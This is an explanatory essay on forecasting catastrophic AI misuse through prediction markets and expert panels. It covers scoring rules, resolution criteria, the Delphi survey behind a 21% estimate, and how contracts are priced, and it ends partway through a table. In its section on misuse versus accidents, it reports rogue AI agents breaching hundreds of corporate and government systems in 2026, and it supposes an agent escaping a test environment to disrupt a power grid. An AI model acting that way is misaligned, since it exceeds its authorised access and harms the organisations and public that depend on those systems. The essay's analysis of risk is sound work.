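# Forecasting catastrophic misuse of AI with prediction markets and expert panels

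## What is forecast, by whom, and how forecasts are scored

Catastrophic misuse of AI means people deliberately using AI to cause mass death or very large damage. Examples would include building a pathogen with a model's help or sending AI agents to shut down a country's power grid. A forecast of such misuse is an estimated probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as a 1% chance by the end of 2030. These forecasts come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens; from panels, where an organiser combines separate forecasts from selected people; and, more recently, from AI models that read the news and produce a probability.

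Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of these panels. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he argued that people who debate policy on AI and biological weapons already assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely state their estimate of it. A published forecast at least gives them a number to disagree with. Karger also acknowledged that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the numbers could be too high or too low.

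### Misuse, accidents and AI acting on its own

Suppose a city's power grid goes down. The operator's own AI controller may have made an error, which is an accident. An AI agent may have broken out of a test environment and disrupted the grid without being told to, which is AI acting on its own. Or an extortion gang may have directed AI agents to shut the grid down. Only the gang's attack is misuse, even though the outage is equally severe in all three cases.

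The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction. It divides risks into malicious use, where someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm; malfunctions, where systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters; and broader systemic harms to society (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, 2026). It counts cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*). In the best-known AI incidents of 2026, rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems, as Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) recounts. The damage resembled a hacker's, but the incidents were not misuse by this test because no hacker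 had ordered them.

Forecasting misuse requires estimating how many people want to cause a disaster, what they could do without AI, which models they can get and who might stop them. These estimates don't help much in forecasting accidents, yet many published numbers combine the two. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. When the panel's members named likely causes, they most often chose critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, then military systems. Deliberate weaponization of AI by people came in a lower tier, alongside transport accidents. The 62% therefore covers both accidents and misuse, and the share due to misuse can't be worked out from that figure alone.

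### Why there is so little to count

Car insurers can estimate next year's crashes by counting last year's, but catastrophic misuse of AI has almost no past cases to count. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a study by Harvard's Belfer Center, told the Harvard Gazette that his group defines a major AI-enabled terrorism event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. That threshold is far below mass death, but the study still treats the first such event as something to prevent.

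The record is also short, because capable AI models are only a few years old, and it soon becomes outdated. A year without an attack is evidence about the models attackers had that year, but weaker evidence about more capable ones. Forecasters can use older attacks carried out without AI, but then have to guess how much AI changes the odds, which is the question at issue. Vox made a related point in 2023 about a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, writing that people know roughly what nuclear bombs and pathogens can do from past experience, and that AI was the threat in the tournament they knew least about.

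Forecasts of catastrophic misuse therefore rest mostly on judgement. Critics think this disqualifies forecasts of the most extreme outcomes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that estimates of human extinction from AI do not come from any validated model or method, and that expressing them as numbers lends authority to what may be guesses. The essay criticizes forecasts of existential risk, not forecasting in general, and one of its writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Much of the objection also applies to forecasts of an attack that kills a few hundred people, because although such an attack is a less unusual event than extinction, there is no validated method for forecasting it either.

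### What a market price means

The typical contract in a prediction market pays $1 if the stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 30 cents, someone who thinks the event is 40% likely will buy, because they expect to collect 40 cents on average for each 30 cents spent, and someone who thinks it is 20% likely will sell. The price moves until buying and selling balance.

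Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when that balance point equals the average belief. In their simplest model traders are cautious in a particular way (the satisfaction they get from money grows with its logarithm), and each buys

contracts = wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price)).

A trader with $1,000 and a belief of 40% who faces a price of 30 cents buys 1,000 × 0.10 / 0.21, or about 476 contracts, for $143. A trader with the same wealth and a belief of 20% sells 476. The two trades cancel, and the price of 30 cents matches the average of the two beliefs. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average that gives more weight to the richer traders' beliefs.

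The price and the share of people who expect the event are different quantities. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while about 62% of people in the polls thought he was more likely to win. Both numbers could be right, because many people thought Bush was only slightly ahead.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz were responding to the economist Charles Manski, who had asked what logical basis there was for reading prices as probabilities. In Manski's model, traders stake everything they own whenever the price differs from their belief, so a price of 33 cents means only that a third of them think the event more than 33% likely. That is consistent with many different average beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when traders show more ordinary caution and their beliefs do not differ too widely, the price is typically within a percentage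 point of the average belief. The gap is largest for prices near $0 and $1. A one-point gap hardly matters for an election, but it is twice the size of the estimate for a disaster that traders on average think 0.5% likely.

### Panels and superforecasters

Members of a panel answer a questionnaire instead of trading. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the yearly probability of a large human-caused epidemic, and reported the median for each group.

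The generalists in such panels are usually superforecasters, people with a documented record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The name dates from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016) reports that more than 25,000 people made over a million predictions on questions like those intelligence agencies give their analysts, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project of the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters in teams of their own. These teams then beat all the other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

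With that many entrants, some forecasters will rank at the top by luck, and their performance should decline the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that superforecasters kept up their performance two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The same article cites a July 2026 analysis in which AI systems matched superforecasters on a regularly renewed set of questions.

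This is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve within about two years. Whether the skill extends further is unknown, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament that Vox covered concede. This matters because experts and superforecasters often disagree. In that tournament, which Hadshar says had 169 forecasters, experts gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe, from any cause, would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year span by 2100, while superforecasters gave 9%.

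### Scoring a forecast

A warning that a country may soon face a currency crisis can hardly ever be proved wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how Tetlock addressed this by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. A scoring rule then calculates a score from the stated probability and the outcome, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect.

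A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives an example of a rule that is not proper. A friend believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%, and you promise to pay her the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she reports her true beliefs, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, it is 0.70, so she does better by exaggerating. Two proper rules are used most in practice.

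The Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It is a penalty, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of sun costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the sun shines and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who really believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any other stated p the algebra reduces to

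expected penalty = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21,

so every step away from the true belief, up or down, adds to the penalty.

The logarithmic score is ln of the probability given to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The 70% forecaster gets ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it is sunny and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it is not, an average of −0.61. Under this rule, too, forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. Raising p slightly improves the score on sunny days at a rate of 1/p and worsens it on other days at a rate of 1/(1 − p). Weighted by the 70% and 30% chances, the gain and the loss balance only at p = 0.7. The table gives the results for someone who believes 70% but states a different probability.

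| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The last row shows the main practical difference between the two rules. A forecaster who is certain and wrong receives a penalty of one point under the Brier score and an unlimited penalty under the logarithmic score. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score when the person asking cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic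 score. Scoring conventions also vary, which can confuse comparisons between tournaments. Waghmare and Ziegel flip the sign of the logarithmic score so that it becomes a penalty, and Neyman's version of the Brier score adds up the error on every possible outcome, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question.

These methods work only if the question is eventually resolved. Human extinction would leave no one to score the forecasts, so, as Harford observes, setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory approach. Forecasts of lesser catastrophes can be scored, but the wait may be decades.

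### Why averages do well

If three forecasters give 50%, 70% and 90% for an event that then happens, their Brier penalties are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast, 70%, has a penalty of 0.09. If the event had not happened, the three penalties would have averaged 0.517, and the average forecast would have had a penalty of 0.49. The reduction is 0.027 either way. It always equals the variance of the forecasts, which measures their spread around the average, so averaging reduces the penalty more when the panel disagrees more. The logarithmic score has the same property, though there the reduction depends on the outcome.

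So the average forecast never scores worse than the mean of the panel members' individual scores. It can score worse than the best member (here the one who said 90%), but the organiser rarely knows in advance who that is. The larger hope is that members have different evidence and make different mistakes, so that the mistakes partly cancel. Wolfers and Zitzewitz make the same assumption when they treat a market price as a good summary of what traders privately know.

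Averaging forecasts does not cancel errors that all the forecasters share. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of respondents had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction, and Vox reasonably raised the risk of groupthink. If forecasters have all read the same essays, averaging a hundred of them may be little better than asking a few.

### Three things to ask for

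People who commission forecasts of catastrophic misuse need a probability, and markets and panels mostly supply probabilities. Many will also want to know which weapons attackers would choose and which models they would use. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the main worries are biological, chemical and cyber, and that the model will probably be either open-weight (anyone can download and run it) or a poorly safeguarded one that its developer still controls. Much more specific forecasts might help attackers as well as defenders.

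Finally, forecasters need to state how they assume governments and companies will respond, but they often don't. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less sure. Two people who agree about AI and attackers can still give different probabilities because they disagree about how governments will respond.

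Published forecasts differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median biosecurity expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The 272 experts in Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%. The AI forecasters Harford cites gave a less than 0.5% chance that AI would kill about a billion people by 2030, whether or not anyone intends it.

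## Defining the event so that the question can be settled

The biosecurity experts' 0.3% a year was a forecast for a single kind of event, while the AI experts' 21% by 2030 covered a wide category of harm, in which a large enough financial loss counted the same as a million deaths. To tell whether the two groups disagree, a reader has to compare the questions' resolution criteria, which are the rules for settling each question as yes or no.

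### How much harm

Most question writers set one threshold in deaths and another in money, and an event that reaches either one counts. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* uses 100 deaths or $1 billion, and a larger Metaculus version uses 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), the Belfer Center study that Casper co-wrote, uses 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that this threshold was meant to match certain laws on frontier AI.

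Other writers use much higher thresholds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind the 21%, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) called harm catastrophic above a million deaths or $100 billion. On Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money, the market *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* lets traders bet on the size of the worst three days, with a thousand deaths counted as equal to a billion dollars.

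Dividing the money by the deaths gives the loss that each writer treated as equal to one death.

| Source | Deaths | Money | Loss equal to one death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Manifold, three-day question | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Metaculus, smaller question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Parry and colleagues | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
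| *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus, larger question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel on AI | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The last column varies by a factor of 20,000, and I doubt any of the writers intended that. The variation changes what people are forecasting. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion and kill nobody, while very little besides a pandemic or a major war kills a million people, so the financial threshold in Saeri and colleagues' definition is the easier one to reach. In the Forecasting Research Institute's question, the death threshold is easier to reach, since an ordinary plane crash can kill 50. Anyone who mainly cares about mass death would do better to ask about deaths alone and put financial damage in a separate question.

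The question's writer also has to decide whether harm can add up over time. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts only losses from a single event. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* originally required one incident or a clearly linked chain of them, but in December 2025 its creator ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count as they accumulated, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. One trader bought "yes" because of AI weapons in Ukraine. The price of 73% therefore includes the chance of deaths from road accidents and ordinary warfare, and nobody can extract a probability of terrorism from it.

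### By when

The biosecurity experts forecast one year, 2028, and the AI experts forecast the five years to September 2030. Converting a yearly probability to a longer period takes one line. The event fails to happen in five years only if it fails to happen in each of them, so

five-year probability = 1 − (1 − yearly probability)⁵.

A 0.3% chance each year gives a five-year probability of 1 − 0.997⁵ = 0.0149, or about 1.5%. A 21% chance over five years corresponds to about 4.6% a year. Multiplying 0.3% by five also gives 1.5%, but this shortcut overstates larger probabilities. Five times 4.6% is 23%, not 21%.

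The formula assumes the same risk every year, which is doubtful when AI models improve every few months. Suppose the risk doubles each year and reaches 0.3% in 2028. The yearly risks from 2026 to 2030 are then 0.075%, 0.15%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.2%, and the five-year total is 2.3%. That is about one and a half times the total under constant risk, but still far below 21%.

A question needs one deadline for the event and another, a year or two later, for the finding that settles it. The Manifold question on 1,000 deaths requires a published report or news article by 31 December 2035. If an attack took place that November and investigators needed a year to reach a finding, the market would settle as "no".

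### What counts as AI's part

In the earlier example, an extortion gang directs AI agents to shut down a city's power grid. Even if the blackout is bad enough to pass every threshold, whether it counts depends on the test each writer chose for AI's role.

The gang's use of AI agents would not count on Metaculus, because both questions require a malfunction and the agents did as they were told. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters put the smaller malfunction event at 80% and the larger one at 40%, but these figures exclude misuse. The forecast for the larger event also depends on few people, since its median rose from 25% with 36 forecasters to 40% with 41.

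It would not count under Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* either, because the AI's actions must be unexpected by its operators. Another set of Manifold questions, on disasters before 2029, excludes an AI that follows the orders of an authorised person. The word "authorised" leaves a strange gap. If the gang runs a model that it downloaded, it is arguably the authorised operator and its attack is out. If it hijacks a power company's own AI agents, the same blackout might be in. (Few people trade these questions, and it shows: at one point the price implied a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance of at least 1,000, which is impossible.)

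Manifold's three-day question depends on who is legally or morally at fault, which would be the gang. The $1 billion question requires that the incident would not have happened without the AI, and its examples include an AI-led cyberattack. The gang's attack would probably qualify if the gang could not have carried it out without AI.

The question on 1,000 deaths comes closest to covering misuse because it names "use or misuse" of an AI system as a possible primary cause. But the AI must be directly involved in the operation, for example by controlling a weapon or making a decision that people then follow. A chatbot that spent months teaching someone to grow a pathogen may not qualify, although biosecurity experts worry most about that kind of help.

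### Who rules, and on what evidence

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) has more careful rules than any of the Manifold or Metaculus questions above. The team that runs the site decides the outcome, looking for broad scientific consensus and requiring either declarations from at least two sources on a list or a credible admission from whoever engineered the pathogen. Because proof may never come, the team asks whether those sources find it "highly likely" that bioengineering caused the event. Human, animal and plant epidemics all count, as do laboratory accidents. Naturally occurring pathogens do not, so a terrorist attack with an ordinary strain of plague would not settle the question as "yes".

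The team also excluded any future findings about the origin of COVID-19, because the pandemic began before the question opened. The exclusion is sensible, since years of argument have not settled that origin and a question that depended on it might never have been resolved.

Secrecy is likely to be common in this field. A government that released a biological weapon would want to hide its violation of international law, and laboratory workers who caused a leak would fear blame. Under most rules, the answer is "no" if no one documents the event by the deadline. That is workable, but forecasters are then estimating the chance that the event happens and that someone establishes it in public.

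Judges can also wrongly blame people for a natural epidemic, and this error matters more than one might expect because human-caused epidemics are so rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the true five-year chance of a human-caused epidemic is 1.5%, and investigators would identify 60% of them. Suppose also that a natural epidemic of the same size has a 10% chance of occurring, and that judges would wrongly blame a laboratory or an attacker 5% of the time. Correct rulings then add 1.5% × 60% = 0.9% to the chance of a "yes" ruling, and false ones add about 10% × 5% = 0.5%. The total, 1.4%, is close to the true 1.5%, but more than a third of it comes from mistakes. A stricter standard of proof would reduce these mistakes but miss more of the human-caused epidemics.

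### Two ways of dealing with attribution

Suppose the police arrest a man who released a pathogen, and find that he had consulted a chatbot for months. Saying that AI caused the attack requires knowing how likely he was to succeed without the chatbot, and no investigation can establish that for one person. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, there may also be no record of its output.

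One solution is a panel that decides what part AI played in an event. Experiments could help the panel by measuring uplift, which is how much access to an AI model increases what a person can do. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices with AI models complete a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of novices without them. In that case, 20 of every 25 successes among the novices with models, or 80%, would be due to the models, assuming that the models never cause someone to fail who would have succeeded alone.

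A panel that blames AI whenever this share is above half would then count every successful attack by a chatbot user, including the fifth that would have succeeded without AI. Had the rates been 8% and 5%, the share would be three in eight, and the same panel would count none of the attacks even though AI had caused more than a third of them. The organiser could instead let the panel rule on the share itself, so that a contract would pay 80 cents on the dollar in the first case and 38 cents in the second. Either way, forecasters have to predict how the panel will rule as well as what terrorists will do.

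The other solution is to define the event without mentioning AI. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its 2025 panel on biological risk. Panel members first forecast the probability of an epidemic, whether or not AI played a part in it. They then gave conditional forecasts, which assume that something else is true, such as that AI matches a top team of virologists on a test. On that assumption, the median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Judges can decide whether such an epidemic occurred without examining the attacker's chat history. They need only its death toll and origin, which health authorities would investigate anyway.

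I think this is the better method for biological attacks, but the difference of 1.2 points is easy to misread. The experts had presumably already allowed for some help from AI in the 0.3%, so to measure AI's whole contribution, the organiser would have to ask for another forecast that assumes no such help. A conditional forecast also reflects whatever else the condition implies. If AI reaches that level by 2026, it is probably advancing quickly in other ways, and some of the extra risk would come from those. The 0.3% also overstates the risk of deliberate attack, because "human-caused" in these panels includes laboratory accidents, as Parry and colleagues state in a footnote.

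Leaving AI out of the event's definition works less well for cyberattacks. Large epidemics caused by people are so rare that any increase would stand out, but cybercrime already causes billions of dollars in damage a year, and AI's share would not be noticeable in the total.

### The study behind the 21%

Saeri, Graham and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists professors, policymakers, risk managers from large companies, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants. The rounds ran in September, October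 and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals, and rated only those they said they knew about. Eighty-four of them rated the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues described each level in ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a power failure across several countries, or a global collapse of democracy each counted as catastrophic.

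The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks that the experts rated most severe and for which Saeri and colleagues give both figures in the text.

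| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had estimates of 10% or more. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks led with 27%.

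The fall from 21% to 12% means that the experts expected modest measures to remove over 40% of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. It is hard to know which measures they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenarios short because they feared that details, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also cannot tell whether the experts thought these risks easier to reduce or whether high estimates have more room to fall. The business-as-usual scenario keeps every existing practice in place, including whatever safeguards AI companies already had in late 2025, although a University of Queensland press statement (2026) wrongly described it as taking "no action" to reduce risk.

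Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their experts know about AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The severity scale leaves a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion. Its thresholds may also not be equivalent across areas of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The category of weapons and cyberattacks ranges from a state's autonomous weapons programme to one person misusing an ordinary chatbot. It also overlaps with the category of dangerous capabilities, so adding the two figures would count some events twice.

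They write that their averages are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. This comparison offers no reassurance about misuse, because the question they cite, the larger one on Metaculus, covers only malfunctions.

### Why 21% and 1.5% are so far apart

Over five years, then, the AI experts' figure is 14 times that of the biosecurity experts. Some differences in wording should narrow the gap, since the epidemic question sets a lower bar for deaths (100,000 instead of a million) and includes accidents. But the AI question also counts financial damage, which almost certainly outweighs those differences. One expert in the Delphi study wrote that cyberattacks already cause more damage each year than the catastrophic level, which the expert took to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. Anyone who reads the scale that way should put nearly all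 100 points on catastrophe, because the damage is already happening. If 14 of the 84 experts had done so, their answers alone would account for 17 of the 21 points. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so others can check how many did.

The Delphi category is also more likely to be met because it counts intangible harms and covers chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons and attacks on infrastructure, as well as epidemics. The severity threshold matters a great deal too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts on the institute's AI panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about the threshold in earlier tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%.

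How the organisers collected and combined the answers probably matters too. The Delphi figure is a mean and the epidemic figure is a median. If nine forecasters say 0.3% and a tenth says 30%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 3.3%. Dividing points among five labelled boxes may also draw people towards equal shares of 20% each. That would help explain why even toxic content and unequal performance across groups received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigation.

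The spread within the epidemic forecasts gives a rough idea of how much the choice of respondents matters. Parry and colleagues also found a median of 0.3%, but a quarter of their respondents said 1% or more, and 1% a year is 4.9% over five years. If the AI experts resemble that more worried quarter, the choice of respondents accounts for a factor of about three. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, reports a similar gap: biological risk experts gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, and superforecasters gave 0.8%. However, the same experts expected fewer biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did.

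If a factor of three or four comes from who was asked, about four is left for wording and method, so my guess is that the choice of people matters about as much as wording and method together. Wording may matter more, because excluding laboratory accidents from the epidemic question would lower the 1.5% and widen the gap. Someone commissioning a new forecast could measure the split by putting both wordings to the same panel.

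## Setting up a prediction market on a rare disaster

A prediction market needs resolution criteria as careful as a panel's, an exchange that will list the contract, traders willing to stake money on it, and someone to rule on the outcome. One example is a contract that pays $1 if a human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people before it expires in two years.

### From listing to payout

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets in the United States and treats their contracts as a kind of derivative. An exchange can list a new contract by certifying that it complies with the law, or it can ask the CFTC for approval first (LexBlog). CFTC-registered exchanges listed just over 220 contracts in 2021 and more than 8,000 types in May 2026, so certification is evidently not much of an obstacle.

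Suppose one trader offers 5 cents for "yes" and another offers 95 cents for "no". The exchange holds the combined dollar until the contract settles, then pays it to whoever holds the winning side. Either trader can sell their position to someone else before then. Because the exchange holds a full dollar for every pair of contracts, a surprise "yes" can't bankrupt it, but traders can't use their money for anything else while they hold their positions.

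Of the two largest platforms, Kalshi has a member of staff settle each contract, while Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority, and the truth is usually the easiest answer to agree on. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that this works most of the time but describes some exceptions. Traders staked over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and voters changed sides several times over one ambiguous jacket before settling on "no". In a market on a US–Ukrainian mineral deal, holders of "yes" waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office and then flooded the system with requests to settle in their favour.

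An epidemic of disputed origin would be very hard to judge, so a client would do better to name the judges in the contract.

### Why the price can stay too high

Suppose the true probability of the epidemic over the whole two years is 0.3%, and a government bond pays a safe 4% a year. "Yes" trades at 5 cents, nearly 17 times what it should be. A trader who knows this could spend $9,500 on 10,000 "no" contracts at 95 cents, which would pay $9,970 on average in two years. The same money in the bond would pay $10,275, so the trader buys the bond and the price stays at 5 cents.

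"No" pays a dollar with a probability of 99.7%, so its value today is

0.997 / 1.04² = 0.922.

Betting against the event is worthwhile only if "no" costs less than about 92.2 cents. A "yes" price of up to about 7.8 cents can therefore persist even if every well-informed trader knows it is too high. If the true probability is 1.5%, the limit rises to 1 − 0.985/1.04², or about 8.9 cents.

There is also a lower limit, below which an informed trader will buy "yes". It is 0.003/1.04², or 0.28 cents, if the true probability is 0.3%, and 1.4 cents if it is 1.5%. Between the two limits, an informed trader has no reason to buy either side, so other traders' hunches can move the price. The gap between the limits is 1 − 1/1.04², or 7.5 cents, whatever the true probability. A price of 5 cents is consistent with any true probability from zero to 5.4%.

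This matters to anyone who plans to act on the price. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a post from the risk-forecasting group Sentinel, suggests that funders commit money in advance and release it when a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. With this contract, the price could reach 5% and trigger the release of money even if the danger had not changed.

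Real prices on rare disasters have been high. Parameter's *Polymarket shuts down nuclear weapon detonation prediction markets amid controversy* reports that a 2023 market on a nuclear detonation peaked at 19%, and that a 2025 version with over $1.7 million in trades hovered around 12%. If the 2025 contract had a full year to run, a safe rate of 4% explains only part of that 12%, because anyone who thought the chance was below 8.5% could have expected to beat a 4% bond by buying "no" at 88 cents. Traders may have thought a detonation was that likely, or they may have wanted more than a bond's return for leaving money on a cryptocurrency platform. If they wanted 10% a year, only those who put the chance below 3.2% would have bet against it.

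### Fees, price steps and thin trading

A fee of 1 cent per contract would raise the limit in the two-year example from 7.8 cents to 8.8 cents. If the exchange allows only whole-cent prices, the lowest possible price is 1 cent, which is more than three times the true probability, even if traders paid no fee and lost no interest.

Few people may trade. If the best offer to buy "yes" is 1 cent and the best offer to sell is 9 cents, a website that displays the midpoint will show a 5% chance, even if nobody has traded at that price. Traders also have little financial incentive to do research. If others will buy 50,000 "yes" contracts at 1.5 cents, someone who discovers that the true probability is 0.3% can expect to make $600 by selling to them, before fees and lost interest.

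Exchanges have little commercial reason to fix this. According to *Mantic Monday*, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in early 2026. The column suggests that exchanges neglect important questions that are slow or hard to settle because sports betting is so profitable.

### Interest, subsidies and shorter contracts

An exchange can address this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes. The Sentinel post mentions 4% annual interest on a Polymarket contract about the 2028 presidential election. If the exchange pays both sides the full safe rate in proportion to their stakes, the 7.5-cent gap disappears. If it pays 3% while bonds pay 4%, the limit in the example falls from 7.8 cents to 2.2, which is still seven times the true probability. Traders also have to trust the exchange, because even with full interest, a 1% chance that it loses their money within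 two years is enough to keep "yes" at 1.3 cents.

Private bettors can keep their money earning returns during a long bet by staking an investment. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox describes a bet with the economist Robin Hanson on whether the first AI to dominate humans will derive from emulations of human brains. The loser owes whatever $3,000 in a stock index fund has grown to by the time the bet is settled.

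A subsidy gives knowledgeable traders someone to win money from. The same Sentinel post describes a hypothetical set of 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity, meaning money available to take the other side of a trade. Hanson designed an automated trader that can provide this liquidity. It uses the logarithmic score, and whoever moves the price earns the resulting improvement in the score multiplied by a fixed sum. If the price starts at 1.5 cents, a sponsor willing to lose at most $1 million can set the fixed sum at about $238,000, which is $1 million divided by ln(1/0.015), or 4.2.

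With a million-dollar subsidy, a trader who knows that the correct probability is 0.3% gains about $1,700 on average by moving the price there. The trade ties up about $383,000 for two years, and the same money in bonds would earn $31,000. So even a subsidy of this size doesn't correct the price unless the stakes also earn interest.

Shorter contracts may not solve this problem, because they reduce the probability that the event happens before the contract ends along with the interest traders give up. The table assumes a constant risk equivalent to 0.3% over two years.

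| Length of contract | True probability | Highest "yes" price that can persist | Price divided by probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
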